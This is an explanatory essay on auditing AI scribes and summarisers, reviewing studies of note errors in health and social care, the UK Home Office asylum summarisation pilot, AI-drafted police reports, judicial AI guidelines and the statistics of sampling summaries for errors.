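Suppose Ana tells an occupational health nurse about her lost sleep, and an AI scribe drafts the note. The health service can audit the scribe by playing it scripted visits, by running it alongside clinicians who write their own notes, or by asking staff and patients what went wrong. With a script, the evaluator knows exactly what the note should contain, but the visit may not resemble a real one. If a real visit isn't recorded, the only evidence of what people said may be their memories.

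### Twenty scribes and two conversations

Supply Ontario, a purchasing agency in Canada, maintains a list of approved AI scribes for health-care providers. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the agency chose them. Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a health professional talking to a patient. Medical professionals from two health organisations then checked the notes the bidders sent back. The Auditor General reviewed the medical professionals' comments on the 20 approved scribes but did not repeat the test.

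Every scribe made at least one type of error. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned or a finding of "no masses". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one conversation, and six did so in both. If those six are among the 17, then 23 of the 40 notes lacked such details.

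The other figures count scribes rather than errors, so a scribe that invented one detail counts the same as one that invented ten. The test also used only two conversations, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could have caused all 12 drug errors, and a different recording might have caused none. No clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, so the test can't show whether they would have done better.

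The vendors also produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the Auditor General points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. If a vendor submitted the best of several attempts, its scribe would do worse in a clinic than in the evaluation.

Accuracy hardly affected which scribes the agency approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A bidder needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for any criterion, so one that scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security could still have passed with 407.

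The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy, bias and security more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the extra weight, saying its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave these matters enough. But vendors only had to declare that they met the mandatory criteria, which is weak evidence of accuracy. The agency agreed to set minimum scores for future purchases. This is probably the more useful change, because without a minimum, a vendor can make up for a low score even on a heavily weighted criterion by scoring well on others.

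Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports criticism of the audit from Will Falk, a health-care consultant. Falk objects that the audit tested scribes from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that it covers how the province bought scribes, not how doctors use them now. His objections are a good reason not to quote the error counts as if they described current products, but they don't excuse the scoring, which would have been just as lenient with newer scribes.

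Falk also argues that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Doctors in Ontario had guidelines telling them to do so, but the scribes did not require them to confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore whether future contracts could require this.

### The PDQI-9

Many audits score notes with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. Raters give a note 1 to 5 points for each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. "Synthesised" means the note shows an understanding of the patient's condition and a plan of care. The total runs from 9 to 45. Researchers testing AI scribes often change the list, for example by adding "free from hallucination" and "free from bias".

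An unfaithful note can still get a high total, because most of the qualities concern how well the note reads. A note that gets 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else scores 41 out of 45, or 91%. The note "Patient had a disagreement at work, now resolved. Sleeping well" would be succinct, comprehensible and consistent, but wrong about Ana.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used both the PDQI-9 and a list of key facts for each visit. They played 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes (A to D) and a free one (E) between December 2024 and February 2025.

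| Scribe | Average PDQI-9 score (of 45) | Key facts missing or wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| B | 38.4 | 23.2 |
| C | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| D | 35.5 | 23.3 |
| E | 32.3 | 46.1 |

The PDQI-9 identified the worst scribe, but it ranked scribe A, which made the fewest errors, fourth. The four commercial scribes had similar error rates, so their ranking by errors could change with other visits. Even so, a buyer who looked only at the PDQI-9 would have had no reason to pick A.

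Across the five scribes, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong, and about three quarters of the errors were omissions. On average, three errors per visit could have caused moderate to severe harm. Only 35.8% of the facts were correct in all five notes, so an audit of one scribe is weak evidence about another.

Anderson and colleagues rated one error as potentially fatal. A clinician planned to immediately admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis and to start an antibiotic. Scribe E wrote that admission would be considered, and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. The note added conditions to a firm decision, which is the reverse of dropping Ben's "if".

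### Two studies with opposite results

In April 2026, researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration published a comparison of notes by AI scribes and clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the clinicians' notes scored higher in all five visits tested. In an Australian trial, reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026), the AI notes scored higher, averaging 37.06 out of 40 compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes. Both studies used modified versions of the PDQI-9.

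| | Veterans study | Australian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5 simulated primary care visits | 18 real outpatient visits |
| AI scribes | 11 | 1 |
| Human notes | Written from the recordings; 18 clinicians took part | Clinicians' ordinary records |
| Raters | 30, who did not know who wrote each note | 1, from the project team |
| Items in the total | 10 | 8 |

The Australian total leaves out hallucination and bias, which Memon and colleagues scored only for the AI notes. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy (4.83 out of 5 against 4.67). The AI notes' higher total came mostly from better organisation (4.67 against 3.89) and thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94), so it doesn't suggest that they were more accurate.

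The way the Australian team checked the notes could also have favoured the scribe, because its rater compared them with a transcript the scribe had produced. If the scribe misheard a drug name, the mistake would look right in the AI note, and the correct name would look wrong in the clinician's. A single rater who belongs to the project team may also be unintentionally generous.

Recording conditions probably explain some of the conflict too. According to Federal Practitioner, a medical news publication, two of the veterans' visits included accented speech, one had background noise and one had speech through a mask. The gaps between human and AI scores were wider in the visit with noise and the visit with a mask. The largest gap was in a visit about back pain, where human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes scored 20.3.

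The conflict between the studies seems to come mainly from how well the AI notes scored. As a share of the maximum, the AI notes scored 93% in Australia and 41% for the back pain visit, while the human notes scored 86% and 88%. Different raters may use the scale differently, but the similar human scores count against another possible explanation, that the clinicians in the veterans study wrote better notes because they had no patients waiting. One Australian doctor's admission to having written "very minimalist letters" before the trial does fit that explanation.

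The veterans study is stronger evidence about unedited AI drafts, because it had more raters and they didn't know which notes were written by humans. But it covered only five visits, and its contracts prevented the researchers from reporting results for each vendor, so the best AI scribe might have matched the clinicians. The Australian trial tested whether AI drafts are better than the notes a hospital files now, which is a more practical question, but 18 pairs and one rater are too few to answer it.

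Neither comparison scored the clinician-corrected note, which is the version that enters the patient's record. According to the Australian abstract, clinicians accepted 58% of AI outputs without modification, but this figure is a ROUGE score from 21 pairs of notes, so it measures word overlap, not the proportion of notes left unchanged.

### Doctors rating their own notes

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real but misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3%. They also scored how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

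| Harm score | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | Attributed the clinician's statement about a dose to a parent |
| 1 | Attributed the clinician's comment about a side effect to the patient |
| 2 | Listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's |
| 3 | Left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living |
| 4 | Left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a medication change |
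| 5 | Left out a scan that the clinician had discussed |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that scored 4 or 5. This scale is more useful than an error count, but it measures only clinical danger. Two of the examples mixed up who said something, and those errors scored only 0 or 1. In a complaint, the same mistake could decide the outcome. An auditor of disputed conversations would need a second scale for harm to a speaker's position.

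Taylor and colleagues also combined the ratings into an overall score. Each of the four error types, including bias, contributes 1 − (0.2 × harm score), so a perfect draft scores 4. A draft with one error of the highest severity still scores 3, so, as with average coverage, the auditor should report the worst error separately.

The 5.3% rate of serious errors may not apply to all 7,545 drafts, because the rated drafts were not a random sample. If it did, about 400 drafts would have a serious error. The doctors had volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts they had been asked to rate. Those who skipped ratings on busy days may have left out the longest and most complicated visits, which would make the error rate too low. Others may have rated a draft because they had noticed something wrong with it, which would make the rate too high. The study can't show which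 effect was larger.

The doctors also judged drafts of their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. The survey defined an omission as something the doctor would have included, so a concern that mattered only to the patient might not count. If the doctor had forgotten Ana's remark about her sleep, the rating would not show that the scribe had left it out.

Editing data can be collected without volunteers, but it is hard to interpret. In the 960 notes with such data, doctors typically changed 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. A doctor may have left a note untouched because the draft was perfect or because they didn't read it. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, which probably reflects the doctors' habits as well as the quality of the drafts.

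### What users notice

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners, of whom 141 used an AI scribe, mostly Heidi Health. Of these users, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% judged the errors to have significant to critical implications. Yet 55% rated the notes as better than standard medical documentation.

These are percentages of doctors, not of notes, and they depend on who answered. The researchers recruited through a website for doctors, and only 21% of those they emailed completed the survey. Another 402 people responded to an advertisement on the site, but the number who saw it is unknown. Only current users answered the questions about errors, so the figures exclude doctors who had stopped using a scribe because of its mistakes. A doctor who rarely checks the notes would report few errors, and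 16% of users corrected no more than a tenth of their notes.

The survey is more useful for deciding where to look for errors. Users most often reported extra errors when several patients or carers were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%), and when the patient's main language was not English (31%). Disputes often involve several speakers, so results from ordinary one-to-one visits may understate the errors in them. One doctor commented that the notes "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice".

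Staff in the Australian trial reported similar problems. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% had seen invented content, including drug allergies, living arrangements and smoking habits. One doctor could not remember whether a passage in a note had come up in the visit, and said, "I'm just trusting what it wrote down". Human review is a weak safeguard when reviewers can check the note only against their memory.

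### From "voices" to "auditory hallucinations"

An AI scribe can change the meaning of an answer by translating it into medical language. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists in Dubai discussed a scribe they had tried on actors playing patients. One psychiatrist asked an actor, "could you hear any voices", and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist praised this as a very good interpretation.

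Bokhari and colleagues were more cautious because the note may imply that the psychiatrist specifically assessed a symptom that the question covered only partly or not at all. Auditory hallucinations can include music or other sounds as well as voices, so a "no" to the question rules out less than the note does. A colleague who reads the note may see no need to ask again.

A safer note would read, "Asked whether she could hear voices, the patient said no." The medical term could follow if the reader can see the question and answer behind it. An evaluator should check both what the clinician asked and what the patient replied. If there was an interpreter, the evaluator also needs to know what question the interpreter put to the patient, as the tests by Rabotin and colleagues showed.

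The same problem could affect Ana. She says she doesn't sleep before certain meetings, and a scribe might write "reports insomnia". This suggests a general sleep disorder and leaves out the meetings, which her employer could do something about. Other clinicians may find the medical term convenient, so the nurse's preferences alone are a poor test of faithfulness.

Bokhari and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who saw the scribe wrongly record a patient's mood as "euphoric". The psychiatrists approved when the scribe left out jokes and words of comfort. Leaving out small talk is reasonable, but if the note also omits a patient's crying, it loses something a psychiatrist might need. The study involved only a few clinicians and no real patients, so it can identify these problems but not show how common they are.

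### Thirty-nine interviews about social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI affects society, published a study of AI transcription tools in social work in February 2026. The tools record a conversation and can draft official documents from it. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, says in the CELCIS webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that the team conducted 39 interviews in England and Scotland, most with social workers who used the tools and the rest with managers and outside experts.

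One social worker found that a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" although the person had never mentioned suicide, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The social worker caught the error before it entered the case notes. Other errors did enter the records, and one interviewee described a child's file that contained wrong names or an irrelevant conversation about somebody's cat. Several social workers also found the drafts too formal and less centred on the person.

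Interviews like these can reveal errors that an evaluator would not have thought to test for. They can't provide an error rate, because the interviewees were not a random sample and could describe only errors that somebody had noticed. Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, suggests in *Scribe and prejudice* that a persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder for a social worker to spot than a false statement. Rickman's swap test on care records is a better way to find such bias.

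Checking the AI drafts took some social workers a few minutes and others hours. Many were enthusiastic about the time they saved, and some reported better conversations because they no longer had to take notes. But one manager wanted to test whether the time saved would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. The extra visit could use up the time they need for checking. Parker argues that employers should protect this time, and adds that local authorities have no detailed comparisons of the tools' accuracy or bias.

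Stephen Morgan, who directs social work for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, gives a more favourable account in the webinar. In a pilot, staff saved up to nine hours a week on average. Morgan also considers the new records more detailed and accurate, but he reports no measurement of accuracy, and the time savings are not evidence of it. Staff must edit every note, and managers do further checks.

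Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. Angela Woods and two colleagues reject this type of comparison in an article for *The Lancet*. According to Durham University's summary, they argue that a scribe is more like another clinician in the room, because it selects and rewords what people say. Morgan's comparison fits a tool that only transcribes, but it fits less well once the tool writes a summary, since a typist might mishear a sentence but would be unlikely to add a suicide risk.

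### Mistakes in notes written by people

AI errors are easier to judge alongside the errors people already make. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems that let them read their clinicians' notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note, 21.1% had found what they considered a mistake, and 42.3% of those patients considered it serious. About 9% of all the readers therefore reported a mistake they considered serious.

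Smaller surveys found somewhat lower rates. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records, as had 12.4% of 210 patients in *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*.

Bell's 21.1% and the 11.5% of California drafts that contained invented content do not show that AI is more accurate, because they measure different things. Bell and colleagues counted patients who had ever found a mistake of any type, and many had read several notes. Of those who had read only one note, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. The patients were also reading finished notes, while the California doctors were rating unedited drafts.

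Selection also affects the patients' figures. Only 21.7% of those invited responded, and patients who had found a mistake may have been keener to take part. Patients with more education reported serious mistakes more often, perhaps only because they were better at spotting them.

*Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* points out that some reports may reflect a disagreement with the clinician instead of an error. That makes the reports more useful for studying disputed conversations. Of the 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes that Bell and colleagues classified, 24 were about things that the note recorded as said or done but the patient said never happened. In one note, a surgeon wrote that a patient had decided against having more tissue removed. The patient said she had asked why the surgeon had not removed more.

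Nobody can settle that disagreement from the note alone. If a clinic uses an AI scribe and keeps the recording, an auditor can check both versions against it. The patient may be mistaken, but the complaint identifies a passage where a wrong summary would matter.

### An audit for the nurse's notes

An occupational health service that wanted to audit notes like Ana's could combine these methods:

1. **Scripted visits.** Write visits that include a disputed event, a hesitant answer, a third person in the room and a range of accents. Staff should run the scribe themselves instead of accepting notes from the vendor. Clinicians should write notes from the same recordings, and raters should score both sets against a list of required content without knowing who wrote them.
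2. **A silent trial.** With consent, run the scribe during real visits while nurses write their usual notes. Give the raters the recording, not just the scribe's transcript.
3. **Random checks in use.** Select the notes by chance, and include some that nobody edited. Compare the recording, the AI draft and the note that the nurse filed.
4. **Patient review.** Ask patients what is wrong or missing, and record disagreements about meaning separately from factual errors.

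The number of visits depends on the decision the service has to make. Researchers are still working on some of these comparisons. At the University of Oxford, for instance, they are comparing general practitioners' notes with AI-generated ones and interviewing patients as well as clinicians.

Only the random checks test the nurse as well as the scribe. If Ana's lost sleep is missing from the draft but appears in the filed note, the nurse has caught the omission. If it is missing from both, the review has failed, even if the nurse ticked a box to confirm the note was correct.

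## Auditing summaries used by police, asylum officials and courts

The two sides of a criminal or asylum case want different things from the record, unlike a nurse and a patient, who usually want the same thing from a medical note. Either side may gain from an error, and small changes of wording can have legal consequences. If Ana took her complaint to an employment tribunal, "Ben apologised for calling her unreliable" would look like an admission. If the summary instead read "Ben said he was sorry 'if it came across that way'", she would still have to prove that he had called her unreliable.

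The person a summary describes may never see it. An asylum applicant may not know that software has summarised the interview, and a suspect may first learn what a police report contains after a judge has relied on it. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the police report is often the only official account of an incident. The report influences whether a judge finds probable cause (enough evidence to justify an arrest or charge), whether a suspect stays in custody, and what plea the two sides negotiate.

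### The Home Office pilot

The UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024 but does not name the model. Sixty decision-makers had the tool in the first pilot and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Those with the tool logged 334 cases, and the comparison groups logged 95.

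On average, the test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. These figures rely on cases the participants logged themselves. Some said they saved very little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, so anyone who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

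Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The evaluation does not give the standard they applied, so the 9% could include summaries with trivial errors as well as summaries that left out a person's reason for fleeing.

Of the users who received the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. This figure measures confidence among a small group, not how often the summaries were wrong. It matches 6 of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first pilot. Only six people answered the second survey, and the Home Office excluded their replies.

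Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group using the Home Office's quality assurance system. Similar proportions passed, and none of the recorded reasons for failure concerned the tool. None of the 11 decision-makers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

### What the screening hides

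This conclusion applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved. Suppose the tool summarises 1,000 interviews, 90 of the summaries are faulty, and one in five faulty summaries would cause a bad decision if used. Without screening, the tool would cause 18 bad decisions. If specialists remove all 90 faulty summaries first, it causes none, and a comparison with ordinary casework shows no effect. The comparison would show the same result even if all 90 would have caused bad decisions.

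The pilot could therefore detect only the harm from errors that the specialists had missed, and it may have been too small even for that. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed. If reviewers had checked 50 decisions from each group and passed 45 in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 12 percentage points in either direction. The interviews add little, because a decision-maker who did not notice an omission could not report being influenced by it.

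The 23-minute saving counts only decision-makers' time. It excludes the time specialists spend screening summaries, which involves reading the transcript to check for omissions. If the Home Office keeps the screening, it has to subtract that time from the saving. The pilot's finding about decisions no longer applies without the screening.

A better test would use closed or invented cases, so that no applicant is put at risk. The Home Office could give each decision-maker the full transcript with an accurate summary, a faulty summary or no summary, chosen at random, and compare the decisions. This would measure how often people catch the tool's errors.

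### The legal opinion and the rollout

In 2026, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they concluded that failing to tell applicants about the Home Office's use of AI is likely to be unlawful. They argue that fairness entitles applicants to know how the Home Office uses it and to receive the summaries of their interviews, because they are well placed to correct them.

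The barristers also warn that a decision-maker who relies on a summary may overlook relevant evidence or base a decision on a factual error. They argue that the Home Office may have a duty to investigate the tool's accuracy, its effect on decisions and the risk of discrimination before using it. The pilot is weak evidence that the Home Office has done this, since it tested decisions only with screened summaries and its sample was too small to compare outcomes for all groups of applicants. But a campaigning organisation paid for this legal opinion, and a court could disagree with it.

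A member of Parliament asked the Home Office about error rates in April 2026. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer dated 20 April, the minister Alex Norris repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% and added that the tool was not yet in operational use. It became operational on 27 April. In reply to another question, about how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris said on 28 April that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not mention specialists screening the summaries.

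Norris also said that arrangements for continuing evaluation and feedback were still "being set out". The pilot's evaluation had recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it continuously in the early stages. Requiring decision-makers to read everything is a sensible safeguard, but it conflicts with the tool's purpose if the tool saves time by letting them read less of the transcript. An auditor could check whether they read the transcript by recording how long they keep it open and whether they find errors planted in practice cases.

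### Police reports from body cameras

In the United States, several companies sell software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. According to the Justice Department's COPS Office, products such as Axon's Draft One and Truleo transcribe the audio and write a draft from it, but cannot interpret the video. The digital rights group EFF quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage as saying that the software will miss anything officers see but don't say aloud. Officers are therefore encouraged to describe events aloud as they happen.

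An officer's commentary can put one side's interpretation into the source. If an officer says "he's reaching for something" while a man is putting up his hands, a checker with only the transcript would pass the summary sentence "The man reached for something." That sentence is viewpoint distortion because it states the officer's interpretation as fact. Only the video could show whether the interpretation was reasonable.

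The best-known error in an AI-drafted police report occurred in Heber City, Utah, where a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had included dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which had been playing in the background.

An error like this is embarrassing but fairly harmless, because nobody who reads the draft will believe it. Plausible errors are more likely to survive review. If officers catch 99% of absurd errors and half of plausible ones, then out of 100 of each, one absurd error and 50 plausible ones will remain in the official reports. The same fault could produce either type. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have quoted someone in the room as saying "I've got a gun". An auditor should therefore treat the frog as a sign that the software confuses background sound with the people present, and test it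 with more believable background dialogue.

A plausible draft may also change what the officer remembers. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, considers this contamination impossible to solve even in theory. Having officers write down what they remember before seeing the draft would preserve an earlier account for comparison, but it would not prevent the contamination.

### Do AI drafts improve police reports?

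The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues tested the quality of police reports in a blinded experiment. They took 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, and sent them to 92 police supervisors who had an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports. The supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which reports were AI-assisted. They gave the AI-assisted reports similar overall scores to the others but rated them lower on accuracy. The difference in accuracy would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

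The supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which makes sense for software that works only from a transcript, but they approved both types at the same rate, about 22%. The ACLU takes the lower accuracy scores as evidence that AI writing does not fool experienced managers. The equal approval rates suggest otherwise, since noticing a report's weaknesses is of little use if supervisors are just as likely to approve it.

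Developers of another system reached a more favourable result. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), experts rated 113 pairs of reports, one in each pair written with the system's help and one without, and did not know which was which. The assisted reports scored slightly higher on all six measures, but the difference was significant for only two, including terminology, where they averaged 4.20 against 3.97.

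The two studies tested different software, so both could be right. Neither result is conclusive, because each study tested six qualities and none of the individual differences would remain significant after a simple correction for multiple comparisons. All six estimates from Adams and colleagues favoured the reports written without AI, which would be unlikely by chance if the scores were independent. They probably aren't, because a supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down for several qualities at once. The supervisors' scores also measure only how accurate a report seems. To measure faithfulness, raters would have to compare each report with the recording.

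The claimed time savings are uncertain too. KQED reports that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, took an average of eight minutes to write a report with Draft One and 23 minutes without it. In a randomised trial at a New Hampshire department, officers with Draft One were no faster than those without it. How carefully officers check their drafts could explain some of the difference between these results, so an evaluator should measure time and uncorrected errors together.

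### The Arizona case and the first draft

In November 2026, ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* reported that a judge had released a man whom a state trooper had arrested on suspicion of driving under the influence. The arrest report ended with a notice that the AI tool Truleo had helped generate it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations and recollections. Judge Daniel Fenzel said he could not meaningfully weigh whether AI had written the factual allegations, so he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time". He left open the possibility that the case would continue.

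The judge did not find that the report was wrong. The department's policy requires troopers to check each draft against the body-camera footage and correct any errors, and a supervisor must then review the report. But a general notice at the end doesn't show which sentences the software wrote or what the trooper changed.

According to the report, the trooper smelled alcohol on the man's breath. Software that works from audio cannot detect a smell, so this sentence could have come from something the trooper said on the recording, from a later edit, or from the software adding a detail common in drink-driving reports. Comparing the recording, the first draft and the edits could show which.

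California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. Agencies must also disclose in the report that AI was used, and record who used the software and which footage it drew on. The draft lets a defence lawyer find out whether an important sentence first came from the officer or the software, though keeping the draft does not make the report accurate.

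### When judges use summaries

A judge writing in the journal Judicature describes testing AI in chambers to summarise witness testimony and draft factual findings. A mistake in such a summary could be harder to challenge than one in a police report, because the parties may not know that the judge read it.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the first edition, from 2024, aimed mainly to raise awareness of the risks, while the second encourages judges to use AI within limits. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses.

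Under the new guidelines, individual judges do not usually have to disclose using AI, just as they do not have to disclose help from a law clerk or a spelling checker. Courts must be open about which tools they use, and should be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved them. The parties could therefore learn that a court has a summariser, but not that a judge used it on their case. If a summary of Ana's testimony left out "I suppose", her lawyer would have no reason to ask about it.

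Comparing an LLM to a law clerk is reasonable, since both select and condense material. But a judge can ask a clerk why a passage is missing. If asked the same question, an LLM may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced the summary. The safest use of an LLM is to help the judge find passages to read in the original.

Quebec's courts issued their own guidelines in September 2026. Saint-Arnaud (2026) reports in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* that the guidelines allow AI for some supporting tasks but not for assessing evidence or for deliberation. Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* that judges may use it to find information in a specified set of sources, but not to characterise or analyse facts or to judge credibility.

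Summaries of testimony are hard to classify under these rules. Searching a transcript for every mention of a knife is finding information, but a sentence such as "the witness admitted carrying a knife" characterises the evidence, because "admitted" implies that the statement is true and counts against the witness. Even a summary made up only of quotations requires a person or an AI to decide which ones matter. A judge who follows the Quebec rules strictly could use AI to index the testimony, but should hesitate to rely on a narrative summary of it.

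### What an auditor needs

An auditor who has only the finished summary can check its grammar and little else. A full audit needs these records:

| Record | What it helps the auditor find out |
|---|---|
| Original recording, including any video | What people said and did, and how they said it |
| Transcript given to the model | Whether an error began before the summary |
| Prompt, settings and model version | Whether the instructions favoured one side |
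| First draft | What the software wrote before anyone corrected it |
| Edits, with names and times | Who changed the text, and when |
| Final version and list of recipients | Which text could have influenced a decision |
| Objections from each side | Which passages the parties dispute |

The prompt may be the hardest to obtain. In *R v Gibson*, the officer's own instructions revealed the attempt to steer the statement, but commercial software also has background instructions that the user never sees. A guest on RTI's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) explains that these instructions differ between vendors and may be part of each vendor's "secret sauce". They might be as simple as telling the model that it is a police expert. Even that could affect whether the model writes "said" or "claimed", so the auditor should see the background instructions, under a confidentiality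 agreement if necessary. A buyer can require this access in the contract.

With the first drafts and the edits, an auditor can assess the software and the reviewer separately. Suppose an audit of 200 randomly chosen reports finds 40 serious errors in the first drafts. Officers corrected 30 of them but introduced four new ones, so the final reports contain 14. An auditor who saw only the final reports would blame the software for the officers' four errors and miss the 30 they corrected. The edits can also reveal one-sided editing that an error count would not show, such as an officer repeatedly deleting suspects' explanations.

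The auditor also needs a standard for what each summary should keep, and in a legal dispute both sides should help write it. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, note that methods based on small facts, or "nuggets", have worked well for automatic evaluation. Nuggets serve the same purpose as content units. For a deposition, which is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial, each side's lawyers could list the required facts before anyone sees a draft summary.

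Each side should then receive the summary and the recording in time to object before a decision. An objection should identify the disputed passage and the relevant part of the recording. If the recording shows that the summary is wrong, the official should correct it. If the recording can reasonably be read two ways, the summary should quote the words and include both parties' interpretations. The original version should stay on file, because a correction made after a decision does not change what the decision-maker read.

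Objections can't replace random checks, because people with lawyers will probably object more often, and an applicant who has just fled a country may be afraid to contradict an official. An asylum applicant also needs the summary in a language they can read, since someone who needed an interpreter for the interview can do little to correct an English text.

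## Turning scores into a decision to use the summariser

Someone has to decide from an audit's fault counts whether to use the summariser, and for which conversations. Suppose Ana's employer records 1,000 staff meetings a month, about 3% of them disputed or emotional, and wants software to write the minutes.

### Sampling ordinary and disputed conversations

The employer should first draw meetings at random from everything the summariser would handle. This group shows how the system performs in everyday use, but 300 random meetings would include only about nine disputed or emotional ones. The employer therefore needs a second group, drawn at random from all the disputed or emotional meetings. Picking memorable quarrels, or summaries that have already drawn complaints, would probably make the error rate look too high.

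Ordinary and disputed conversations need separate results. Suppose the evaluator finds a severe error in none of 300 ordinary summaries and in nine of 100 disputed ones. The combined rate is 2.25%, which describes neither group. If the evaluator had tested 300 disputed summaries instead of 100 and found the same error rate among them, the combined rate would be 4.5%, although the summariser would be no worse.

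As in the transcript check, a sample with no errors still leaves an upper limit on the true rate, and the evaluator can calculate it exactly. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 summaries without a severe error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the evaluator checks 300 meetings and finds no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At 1,000 meetings a month, that could still mean up to ten severe errors a month. Finding one error in the 300 meetings would raise the upper limit to 1.6%. The evaluator must choose the sample size in advance, because adding meetings until the result looks acceptable makes the limit invalid.

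For nine faulty summaries in 100, the evaluator may want both ends of the range. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives them:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of faulty summaries (0.09), n is the number of summaries (100) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is roughly 5% to 16%. Ninety faulty summaries in 1,000 would narrow it to about 7% to 11%.

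These formulas assume that the summaries are independent. Fox and colleagues report that 31.3% of 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes had at least one verified failure, with a 95% interval of 27.0% to 35.6%. The notes came from only 142 consultations, so one difficult consultation could cause failures in several notes. The Wilson formula, which does not account for this, gives a slightly narrower interval of 27.6% to 35.2%. The definition of a failure mattered more, because the rate fell to 24.8% when the researchers excluded invented identity details and dates, which a patient record would normally supply.

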